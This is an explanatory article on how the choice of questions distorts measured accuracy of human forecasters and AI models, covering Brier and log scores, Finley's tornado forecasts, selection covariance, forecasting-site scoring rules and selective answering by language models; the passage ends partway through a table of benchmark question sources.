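# How the choice of questions distorts measured accuracy in forecasters and AI systems

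## Why does an accuracy score depend on which questions were asked?

A question selection effect is the difference between a forecaster's or AI system's accuracy on the scored questions and its accuracy on all the questions that a claim about it covers. This difference can arise whenever the scored questions aren't chosen at random, and in practice they almost never are. Visitors to forecasting sites answer the questions that interest them. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, list questions that attract bettors. Researchers who build benchmarks (standard question sets for testing AI models) sometimes remove every question that existing models already answer correctly, a practice called adversarial filtering. The resulting averages can be correct and still mislead readers, because the scored questions don't resemble the ones readers have in mind.

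Meteorologists were arguing about a version of this problem by 1884, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Psychologists adopted that vocabulary for forecasting tournaments, in which many people assign probabilities to elections, wars or market moves and an organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. Researchers who test language models as forecasters now use the same scores, so they face the same problem. It arises even with the best possible scoring rule.

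### Scoring one forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The usual way to grade that number goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Rain gives (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a dry day gives 0.7² = 0.49. The average of these squares over many questions is the Brier score. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and somebody who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure.)

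The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better. The two scoring methods differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, which barely changes the average over a long record. The logarithmic score is minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity however many other questions the forecaster answered.

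Brier's worry was that forecasters would study the scoring formula instead of the weather, a habit he called "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Call that belief q and the stated probability p. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

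The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Honesty also gives a better expected logarithmic score, −0.61 compared with −0.76 for saying 90%.

Many natural-looking scores fail this test, including the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of p expects a distance of 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest when p is 1, so the forecaster does best by feigning certainty. Percentage correct has a different weakness, since it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept percentage correct as a sanity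 check on yes/no questions but never as the main measure.

### The same skill, different scores

The choice of questions affects the score through the second term of the formula, q(1 − q). Let q now stand for the true chance of the event or, for readers who distrust that idea, how often such events happen among cases that nobody could have told apart beforehand. A forecaster who knows q exactly and reports it still expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on questions with a 5% chance. The expected score is about five times worse on the first kind, and more skill could not improve it.

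No strictly proper scoring rule that uses only the forecast and the outcome can remove this dependence on the questions. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is one such rule, and under it a flawless forecaster expects −0.69 on even-chance questions and −0.20 on questions with a 5% chance. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves a general theorem which implies that, under any strictly proper rule, a perfectly informed forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probability. Such a function has no flat or straight stretches, so the expected score must vary with the true probability, even though the forecaster is equally well informed on every question.

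Giving two forecasters different questions can be enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose forecaster B knows the true chances and forecaster A is off by roughly 15 percentage points each time. Each easy question has a 5% chance of "yes", and each hard one has a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Easy share of questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
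| A | 0.07 | 0.27 | 80% | 0.110 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.2095 |

B is more accurate than A on both the easy questions and the hard ones, yet B's average score is nearly twice as bad. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. If both forecasters answered A's mix of questions, B would score 0.088 and A would score 0.110, where lower is better. On B's mix, B would score 0.2095 and A would score 0.230. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this distortion, because properness concerns only what a forecaster should say on a given question.

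Gneiting and Raftery draw the practical moral: scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and otherwise an analyst has to disentangle how predictable the events were from how good the predictions were. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, put it in terms of two weather forecasters, one predicting rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix. (Their title refers to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together.)

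In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), the topic of the questions affected scores far more than the choice among the Claude models did. The study put 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six language models from 2024 and 2025, without letting them search the web. On events that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models' average scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, a spread of 0.009. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports, a difference of 0.069.

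The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 4.1 had lower (better) Brier scores than Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, on both weather (0.123 versus 0.171) and sports (0.205 versus 0.216), though the sports gap is small enough to be noise. But if Qwen were tested only on weather and Opus only on sports, Qwen would score better. These results don't show why weather was easier. The models may have known more about it, or the outcomes may have been more lopsided. Li and colleagues caution that a difference in raw Brier scores between topics needn't mean a difference in calibration.

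### Finley's tornadoes

In the oldest well-documented case, one outcome was much more common than the other. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, each amounting to "tornado" or "no tornado". *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Of his 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts, 23 were wrong. In total, 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

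Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Tornadoes had appeared on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley still did much better than guesswork. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that random guessing with the same number of warnings would have produced about 2 hits, compared with Finley's 28. In the same year as Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). The result is 0.523, whereas guesswork would score about zero.

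Always answering "no tornado" is more accurate than Finley's forecasts overall, but that result depends on which forecasts are counted. In the monthly results Murphy reprints, Finley got 550 of the 558 eight-hour forecasts issued in May right, or 98.6%. Tornadoes appeared on 14 of those occasions, so always answering "no tornado" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Finley was therefore more accurate than the constant answer on these forecasts, but less accurate on the March, April and sixteen-hour May forecasts.

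Murphy had earlier, in 1973, published what is still the standard way to take such a result apart. His decomposition splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term in the decomposition is either a score or a difference between two scores. The scores come from three sets of forecasts. The first set is the forecasts as issued. The second is the corrected forecasts, which replace each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster stated that probability. The third gives the overall base rate, the share of "yes" outcomes, every time. Reliability is how much the correction improves the score, so it is near zero for a well-calibrated forecaster. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant base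 rate. Uncertainty is the score of the constant base rate, which equals the base rate times one minus the base rate.

If Finley's statements are treated as probabilities of 1 and 0, his Brier score is 95 wrong answers out of 2,803, or 0.0339. Uncertainty accounts for 0.0179 of this. Resolution, which reflects his skill, lowers the score slightly, by 0.0025. Reliability adds 0.0186, because Finley in effect claimed certainty for warnings that came true 28% of the time. If he had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", he would have scored 0.0153 and beaten a constant forecast of the base rate.

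The uncertainty term in the Brier score describes the set of questions rather than the forecaster, and a larger value means more room to improve on the base rate (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). The term is a workable measure of question difficulty for rain forecasts at a single station. It is a poor one for a tournament that mixes elections, epidemics and share prices because, according to Merkle and Hartman, the base rate then depends on arbitrary labels.

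A set of 200 questions of the form "will this government fall?", of which 10 resolve "yes", has a base rate of 5% and an uncertainty of 0.0475. Rewording 100 of them, including five of the ten "yes" questions, as "will this government survive?" raises the base rate to 50% and uncertainty to 0.25. Nobody's forecasts have become better or worse, since a 5% chance of falling is a 95% chance of surviving and gets the same Brier score. The resolution term also grows by 0.2025, offsetting the rise in uncertainty.

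### How selection moves an average

The target population is all the questions that a claim about accuracy covers, such as every question in a tournament or every geopolitical question an intelligence agency might pose next year. The selected set is the questions actually asked, answered and scored. People usually quote the average accuracy on the selected set as if it were the average for the target population.

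The difference between the two has an exact formula. Number the questions in the target population from 1 to N. Let s be the score that the forecaster gets, or would have got, on a question, and let R be 1 if the question is in the selected set and 0 if it isn't. The average of R over all N questions is then the share selected, f. Multiplying s by R wipes out the scores on the unselected questions, so

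mean score on selected questions = mean(R × s) / f.

Subtract the mean score on all questions and put everything over f:

difference = [mean(R × s) − f × mean(s)] / f = Cov(R, s) / f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between selection and score. It is positive when the selected questions tend to have higher scores, negative when they tend to have lower ones, and zero when there is no linear relation. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the identity for survey samples and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. Because the identity is purely algebraic, it holds for any set of scores and any way of choosing questions, random or not.

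Suppose the target population is 100 questions, half easy and half hard, on which forecaster A would average 0.17. A answers 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones, the same 80% mix as before. The mean of R × s is (40 × 0.07 + 10 × 0.27)/100 = 0.055. A answers half the questions, so the covariance is 0.055 − 0.5 × 0.17 = −0.03. Dividing this by one half gives −0.06, which is the difference between 0.17 and the 0.110 in the table. B answers 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones, which raises B's score by about the same amount, from 0.149 to 0.2095.

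Meng also writes the identity as a product of three factors: the correlation between selection and score, the square root of (1 − f)/f, and the standard deviation of the scores. Here f is the share of the target population that the selected questions make up. The number of questions matters only through f, which is tiny for an open-ended target like "world events", so even a large number of questions doesn't protect against a skewed average. Suppose the selected set is one question in a thousand and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. A correlation of just 0.02 between selection and score, too small to see on a scatterplot, then shifts the average by about 0.06, roughly three times the real difference in skill between A and B.

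For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between appearing in the survey data and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

Calculating the covariance requires scores on the questions outside the selected set, which nobody has. Without them, the formula can't be used to calculate the size of the error, but it still shows what to check about a selected set, namely whether anything that affected which questions were included also affected how well the forecaster would do on them.

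### Level, calibration and rank

People use accuracy scores to support claims about level (this model's Brier score is 0.11), calibration (events to which this model assigns a 30% probability happen 30% of the time), and rank (this model forecasts better than that one). The choice of questions can invalidate one of these claims without affecting another.

Level is the most fragile. The covariance identity applies to it directly, and any tilt toward easy or hard questions moves it.

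The choice of questions distorts forecasters' ranking less than their scores, provided they all answer the same questions. When the identity is applied to the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question, anything that makes a question equally hard for both cancels out. If A and B both answer only hard questions, they score 0.27 and 0.25. Each score is about 0.10 worse than that forecaster's average over the whole target population, but their order is still correct.

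The ranking of forecasters is reliable across different mixes of questions only when they have similar strengths and weaknesses. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters using scores where lower is better. The first predicts rare events perfectly but does no better than the base rate on coin-flip questions, scoring 0 and 0.25. The second does no better than the base rate on rare events but has some insight into coin-flip questions, scoring 0.0475 and 0.15. On an even mix, the second forecaster does better, averaging about 0.10 against 0.125. The first takes the lead once rare events make up more than about 68% of the set. Both forecasters answered every question, so their ranking changes only because the mix does. Choosing the right mix requires first naming a target population.

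A calibrated forecaster can look miscalibrated when questions with the same forecast are selected by outcome. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 100 questions and 30 of the events happen, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Someone then builds a test from these questions, keeping all 30 events that happened but only 35 of the 70 that didn't, because non-events make less interesting questions. Now 30 of 65 events happened, or 46%, and the forecaster appears to have badly underestimated their probability. Selecting questions by forecast alone doesn't cause this problem. If a test includes only the questions on which a calibrated forecaster said 30%, about 30% of those events will still have happened, although the average Brier score will be near 0.21 whatever it was on the full set.

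### When the unanswered questions matter

Whether anyone can correct a distorted average depends on why the other questions have no score. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976, whose central term, missing at random, is misleading. Scores are missing at random if the chance that a question went unanswered depends only on recorded facts, such as its topic or opening date, and not, among questions alike in those facts, on how well the forecaster would have answered. If questions went unanswered purely by chance, for example because a server crashed on arbitrary days, their scores are called missing completely at random.

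Forecaster A skipped 10 of the 50 easy questions and 40 of the 50 hard ones. We can correct A's average score if the difficulty labels were recorded and if, within each group, A skipped questions for reasons unrelated to how A would have done on them. Since the target population is half easy and half hard, we give equal weight to A's averages of 0.07 on the easy questions and 0.27 on the hard ones, which gives the correct score of 0.17.

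Now suppose that A read all 50 hard questions, answered the 10 that A had some feel for, and would have averaged 0.33 on the other 40. A's true average is then 0.318 on hard questions and 0.194 overall, but the same reweighting still gives 0.17. Statisticians call this situation *missing not at random*. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) uses the older word "non-ignorable" for any selection that varies with the unseen values. A's record can't distinguish this case from the previous one, because it has no scores for the 40 skipped questions.

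Even specialists disagree about the definition of "missing at random". *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) describes a dispute over a data set with no missing values. One statistician called the data missing at random, which is always true of fully observed data under Rubin's original wording. Another, Diggle, objected that the chance of observing a value depended on the value itself, so some values could have been missing. The narrower reading may be enough for scoring a tournament that is already over, but anyone who wants to rely on the same procedure next year also has to address Diggle's objection.

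Most forecasting tournaments probably violate the assumption that answers are missing at random. Merkle and colleagues had forecasts from 1,593 people on 199 geopolitical questions, collected between 2011 and 2013 for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They judged that the assumption was unlikely to hold for the full data, so they analysed only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-option questions. This removed most of the gaps but, as they acknowledge, it made the results depend on which people were selected instead of which questions were answered, because people who answer nearly every question differ from those who answer occasionally.

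## What happens when forecasters or models choose which questions to answer?

Forecasters often have a good reason to skip questions, because under several common scoring rules, skipping the right ones improves their score. Even a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since properness has no bearing on whether people answer.

### When skipping pays

Suppose a calibrated forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.12. If they give a new event probability q, they expect a score of q(1 − q), so answering improves their expected average only when q(1 − q) is below 0.12, which means q is below about 14% or above about 86%. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove more generally that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly.

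Any forecast between about 35% and 65% is certain to worsen an average score of 0.12, because even the better outcome leaves an error of more than 0.346, which gives a squared error above 0.12. The range of questions to avoid widens as the average improves. Once the average has fallen to 0.05, only questions with probabilities below about 5% or above about 95% are worth answering. Someone who chooses questions this way ends up with an excellent score by answering only questions whose outcomes are nearly certain.

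Forecasters can also have sensible reasons to be selective, though this can look similar to choosing easy questions to improve a score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises them to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts, which is good advice for using their time. Sempere and Lawsen object that people who commission forecasts need answers to particular questions, so a forecaster's skill at finding easier ones doesn't help them.

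One repair is to subtract the crowd's score on the same question, so that difficulty shared by everyone cancels out. But if the site averages these differences, a forecaster can lower their average by answering a question on which they beat the crowd by less than they usually do. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Answering 0% beats the crowd by 0.05², or 0.0025 (0.005 on Brier's original doubled scale). Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a good forecaster would have a better average if they skipped this question, even though they know the outcome.

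Adding up the differences instead of averaging them solves that problem, since every positive difference raises the total, but it also rewards people for answering questions they know nothing about. Say two people have forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer copies the midpoint, 40%. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the newcomer's is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the newcomer gets 0.16. The newcomer beats the average by 0.04 either way. Copying the average works whenever the earlier forecasts differ, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately and the average forecast avoids the largest ones.

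One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on the site Metaculus, judged that under its old points system a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. They also found at least one forecaster in the top 10 who had done worse than the community prediction on the same questions. Copying slows the crowd's response to news, because people who copy the crowd on hundreds of questions rarely update their forecasts.

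### The rules on two forecasting sites

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site whose parent organisation recruits superforecasters, people with sustained top performance, from its top 2%. The site's Accuracy Score compares each forecaster with the median Brier score among everyone who had a forecast standing that day. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula for a single question:

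Accuracy Score = (mean daily Brier score − mean daily median score) × share of days with a forecast.

Lower scores are better, and a score below zero means that the forecaster beat the median participant. Days without a forecast add zero to the score, the same as matching the median. This rewards forecasters for answering as early as possible when they expect to beat the median, and for skipping the question or answering late when they expect to do worse.

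Schuler and colleagues object to rewarding late forecasts. In their example, a question stays open for two days and the event then happens. Two people give it a 25% chance, one on both days and the other only on the second. The early forecaster gets 0.5 and the late one gets 0.25, although they made the same mistake and the late one had an extra day's news.

The proposed replacement assigns the worst possible error, 2 on the doubled scale, to every day without a forecast. Forecasters then can't improve their scores by skipping days, but the rule seems worse than the problem it fixes, because rankings would mostly reflect how often people forecast. Someone who forecasts perfectly on half the questions and skips the rest would average 1.0, while someone who answers 50% to everything would average 0.5 and rank higher.

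The rule also has a more technical fault when questions resolve early. If the event happens two weeks into a planned year, the site calculates the share of days over those two weeks only. Sempere and Lawsen work through an event with a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and no chance afterwards. The forecast from the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but counts for only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% and says so has an expected score of 0.081, but could improve it to 0.026 by saying 74%. The rule therefore isn't proper, even though it starts from a Brier score.

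Sempere and Lawsen's real example is a question about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast began implausibly high. That fits the incentive, but it is only one question, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anybody inflated their forecast deliberately.

According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus closes this loophole by counting every day up to the planned closing date and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. Its main measure is the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Peer scores on each question sum to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average.

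Under the tournament rules that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, a participant's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, and each skipped question counts as zero. (Questions that overlap heavily with others can carry less weight.) Prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, so twice the total earns four times the money. Participants therefore gain from answering early and from answering every question on which they expect to beat the field. The community prediction usually earns a positive Peer score, so copying it would help here too. Metaculus hides the community prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, and forecasts made during that period can carry extra weight.

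Metaculus also awards medals for Peer Accuracy, which is meant for people who concentrate on fewer questions and therefore has to be some kind of average. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it tried a minimum of 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. With a higher or lower minimum, different people came out on top, but they too had barely met it.

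The version in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* divides the sum of a user's Peer scores by their total coverage. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which the user had a forecast standing, so ten questions answered from start to finish add up to 10. If a user's total coverage is below 30, Metaculus divides by 30 instead, which has the same effect as adding scores of zero until coverage reaches 30.

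A forecaster with ten fully covered questions and an average of +20 therefore gets 200/30, or 6.7. Another question with an expected score of +5 would raise that to 6.8. But for someone with 40 questions and the same average, the extra question would lower the result from 20 to 19.6. Forecasters thus have an incentive to skip questions where they have a small edge only when they are above the threshold. Metaculus acknowledged that strategic users might avoid some questions for this reason. It raised the possibility of letting users irrevocably exclude a question from their average before making their first forecast on it. Their forecasts would then contribute to the crowd's prediction, but the medal would still depend on which questions they chose to count.

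A separate medal for Baseline Accuracy ranks users by the sum of their scores relative to a constant 50% forecast. A calibrated forecaster expects to score at least zero on every question, so answering more questions never lowers their expected total and usually raises it.

All these rules give an assumed score to the questions a forecaster skipped. A zero Peer score amounts to assuming that the forecaster would have done as well as the average participant, and Schuler and colleagues' penalty to assuming that they would have been as wrong as possible. Organisers chose these values for their effect on participation, not as estimates of how anybody would have done.

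### Do good forecasters answer more questions, or easier ones?

The incentives suggest that forecasters who choose their own questions will have average scores that overstate their skill, and many researchers take this for granted. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) write in *An IRT forecasting model* that "one can safely assume" forecasters select questions strategically. They think people favour subjects they know, or events that look easy to predict, and so typically appear more skilled than they are.

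Bo and colleagues analysed the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters in the US intelligence tournament mentioned earlier. Its organisers had told participants to minimise their average Brier score across the events they chose to forecast, so participants could improve their scores by skipping hard questions. Over three years the project collected about 458,000 forecasts from more than 4,300 people on more than 300 events, and almost 66% of the possible combinations of person and event had no forecast. Bo and colleagues assume that people skipped questions strategically, but the number of gaps doesn't show this, because someone who signs up in September and loses interest by November leaves the same kind of gap.

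In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) asked whether good and bad forecasters select questions differently and, if so, whether those choices could help to estimate ability. They extended their item response model to include which questions each person chose, and compared it with a simpler model. They found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and that the selection record added information beyond the forecasts.

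How often people answer questions can be evidence of their skill. Suppose half the forecasters in a tournament are strong and half are weak, and that strong ones answer any given question with a probability of 60% and weak ones with a probability of 30%. A newcomer answers three of the first five questions. The probability of that exact pattern of answers and skips is 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.035 for a strong forecaster and 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.013 for a weak one. The chance that the newcomer is strong therefore rises from 50% to 72% before any question has resolved. This evidence is most useful for people with short records, because their Brier scores are mostly noise.

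This result and Bo and colleagues' premise can both be true, since the result is about how many questions people answer and the premise is about which ones. If both are true, raw averages would be especially misleading, because people who answer only a few questions have much more room to pick easy ones than people who answer nearly all of them. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, B would score 0.149 by answering all 100. A, who is less accurate, would still look better with a score of 0.110, largely because A answered fewer questions and most of them were easy.

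Merkle and colleagues suggest that a rating based partly on selection could also encourage people to participate, but this incentive might undermine the rating. If weak forecasters learn that answering more questions raises their estimated ability, they can answer everything, and the number of answers will no longer distinguish them from strong forecasters. The link between participation and skill was measured among volunteers who had no such incentive, so it may not hold on a site that rewards people for answering more questions.

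Knowing which questions to skip can be a sign of skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters, including how many questions they answer and how often they skip "impossible" questions, those where none of the offered answers is correct. It ranks five categories of measures roughly by how closely they relate to skill. Measures based on past accuracy come first, measures of agreement with other forecasters second, and behavioural measures, including these two, third.

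Ordinary people may be less able to pick the questions that suit them than the idea of strategic selection implies. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which novices recruited online ranked 25 questions about economics, politics and conflict by how much they wanted to forecast them. In the first experiment, all of the roughly 300 participants received their top three. Half knew this, and the rest were told that the questions had been assigned at random. The two groups were almost equally accurate, differing by 0.05 standard deviations. Because everyone got their favourites, this shows only that feeling free to choose made no detectable difference to accuracy.

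In the second, more relevant experiment, 270 people each forecast three questions from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25. If people can recognise which questions they will forecast well, those with longer menus should have been more accurate. Widmer and colleagues found no evidence that shorter menus hurt accuracy, though the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects.

By contrast, in an earlier study by Bennett and colleagues, crowds who chose their own general-knowledge questions gave more accurate combined answers than crowds with assigned questions. People can often tell whether they know a fact, but it is harder to tell whether they will predict next month's gold price well, and a novice may have no idea. Experienced forecasters who have seen hundreds of their own scores probably choose better, but the forecasting experiments didn't include them. The assumption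 that choosing questions inflates scores needs more support, at least for novices.

### When an AI system may decline to answer

Language models and other AI systems can also skip questions, either because someone instructs them to answer only when confident or because their developers set a confidence threshold. Evaluators then need both coverage (the share of questions the system answered) and accuracy on those questions. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 540 right, it is 90% accurate at 60% coverage. Had it answered all 1,000, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 54%, if it got the other 400 wrong, to 94%, if it got them all right. Evaluators can't narrow that range using the 600 answers without making some assumption about the skipped questions.

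Sometimes the range doesn't matter. If a doctor uses the model's answer when it offers one and otherwise asks a colleague, then 90% accuracy at 60% coverage describes the situation well. But that figure is a poor basis for comparing the model with another that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. For that comparison, an evaluator has to estimate how accurate the first model would have been on the questions it declined.

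The estimate requires that skipped answers be missing at random and that every kind of question have had some chance of being answered. A fixed confidence threshold violates the second condition. If a model declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, there are no answered questions at 60% confidence that could be reweighted to represent the skipped ones.

The practical solution is to make the model answer a random sample of the questions it would have skipped. Say the evaluator draws 40 of the 400 and the model gets 18 right, or 45%. Its estimated accuracy on all 1,000 questions is then (540 + 0.45 × 400)/1,000 = 72%, give or take about 6 percentage points, which is no longer clearly different from the other model's 75%. Human tournaments could do the same by assigning each participant a few questions at random, although people can refuse.

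Coverage also depends on how the test scores skipped questions, as it does on forecasting sites. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and a skipped question earns nothing. If a model assigns probability c to being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)k, which is positive only when c exceeds k/(1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Low coverage may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than the model's knowledge. Ranking the questions by the model's confidence and measuring how accuracy changes as coverage rises is usually more informative. If accuracy stays flat, the model's confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

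### A model that chose its own conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, let OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose its own test questions. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model was to include only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be obscure and half moderately well known, to stop it from picking only the easiest problems. It assigned a probability to each one in August 2026. Several instances of the model then worked on the list for almost three weeks, with access to the web and numerical software.

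Thirteen conjectures had to be removed before the list could be scored, leaving 87. Eight had been settled before the model gave its probabilities, including two that it had solved itself while compiling the list. Three more had no clear true-or-false form. For the other two, the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the wording and didn't settle the question originally intended.

The model solved 9 of the 87 conjectures left after pruning, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. Its average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time. The pruning made little difference to these results. With all 100 conjectures included, the model solved 13 and its average stated probability was 0.624.

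The model's probabilities were far too high, but they still contained useful information about which conjectures it would solve. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one. The model scored 0.714, where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their results, regrouped by cut-off, show how the model would have done if it had attempted only the conjectures to which it gave the highest probabilities.

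| Lowest stated probability attempted | Conjectures attempted | Coverage of the 87 | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 10% | 3 | 33% |
| 70% | 26 | 30% | 6 | 23% |
| 60% | 45 | 52% | 7 | 16% |
| 50% | 87 | 100% | 9 | 10% |

A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start at the top of this list, but the percentages on it are badly misleading. The ranking is far from dependable even at the top, where the model failed on the only conjecture it rated at 90%.

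Nine successes are also very few for judging a ranking. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.52 to 0.91. That calculation treats the successes as independent, but one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three. If those five count as two discoveries, the AUROC of 0.714 is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears.

The gap between 62% and 10% is much too large to be luck, but the model chose these conjectures because it had given them high estimates. Choosing this way tends to pick out estimates that are too high, so the model might be less overconfident about conjectures that somebody else chose.

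The experiment also can't show how good the model was at choosing conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues point out that it provides no information about those rated below 50%, because the model left them out. A success rate of 10% would be evidence of good selection if the model could have solved only 1% of the conjectures it passed over, but would suggest no selection ability if it could have solved 10% of them. Finding out would require having the model try a random sample of the rejected conjectures, the same remedy as for the model that skipped 400 questions.

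## What happens when questions are picked because they interest someone?

Even a forecaster who answers every question is scored only on the questions somebody thought worth asking. Users and question writers shape what appears on a forecasting site, and whoever reports the results can choose which questions to include. A site full of football bets can publish a correct average score that is very little help in judging its forecasts of wars or recessions.

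### Sports, crypto and armed conflict

A contract on a prediction market usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. The companies that run these markets have good reason to list whatever people want to bet on. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), an essay by the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, puts sports at roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of the money traded on Polymarket. The author judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on the two sites (3.5%) to be potentially useful as information.

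An accuracy figure for a whole exchange mostly describes a few popular topics, and which topics those are depends on whether the analyst counts contracts or trades. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, sorted 210,608 Kalshi contracts by topic. Crypto made up 36% of the contracts but only 10% of the trades, while sports made up 26% of the contracts and 67% of the trades. Politics made up 3% of the contracts.

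Mixing topics can also hide miscalibration. Le fitted a curve to how often events happened at each price. Political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, and weather events at the same price about 69% of the time. If 30% of the trades at 75 cents were political and the rest were about the weather, the events would happen 75% of the time. The exchange would look perfectly calibrated at that price, although the price would be too low for political events and too high for weather events.

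Researchers who test AI forecasters often take questions from these sites, so their tests also reflect what the sites' users find interesting. Paleka and colleagues reprint a breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. The six largest sources of those questions are listed below.

| Source | Questions | Largest category | Share of that source |
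|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of armed conflicts | 3,220 | Security and defence | 100% |
| Polymarket | 914 | Sports | 51% |
| Metaculus | 722 | Science and technology | 24% |
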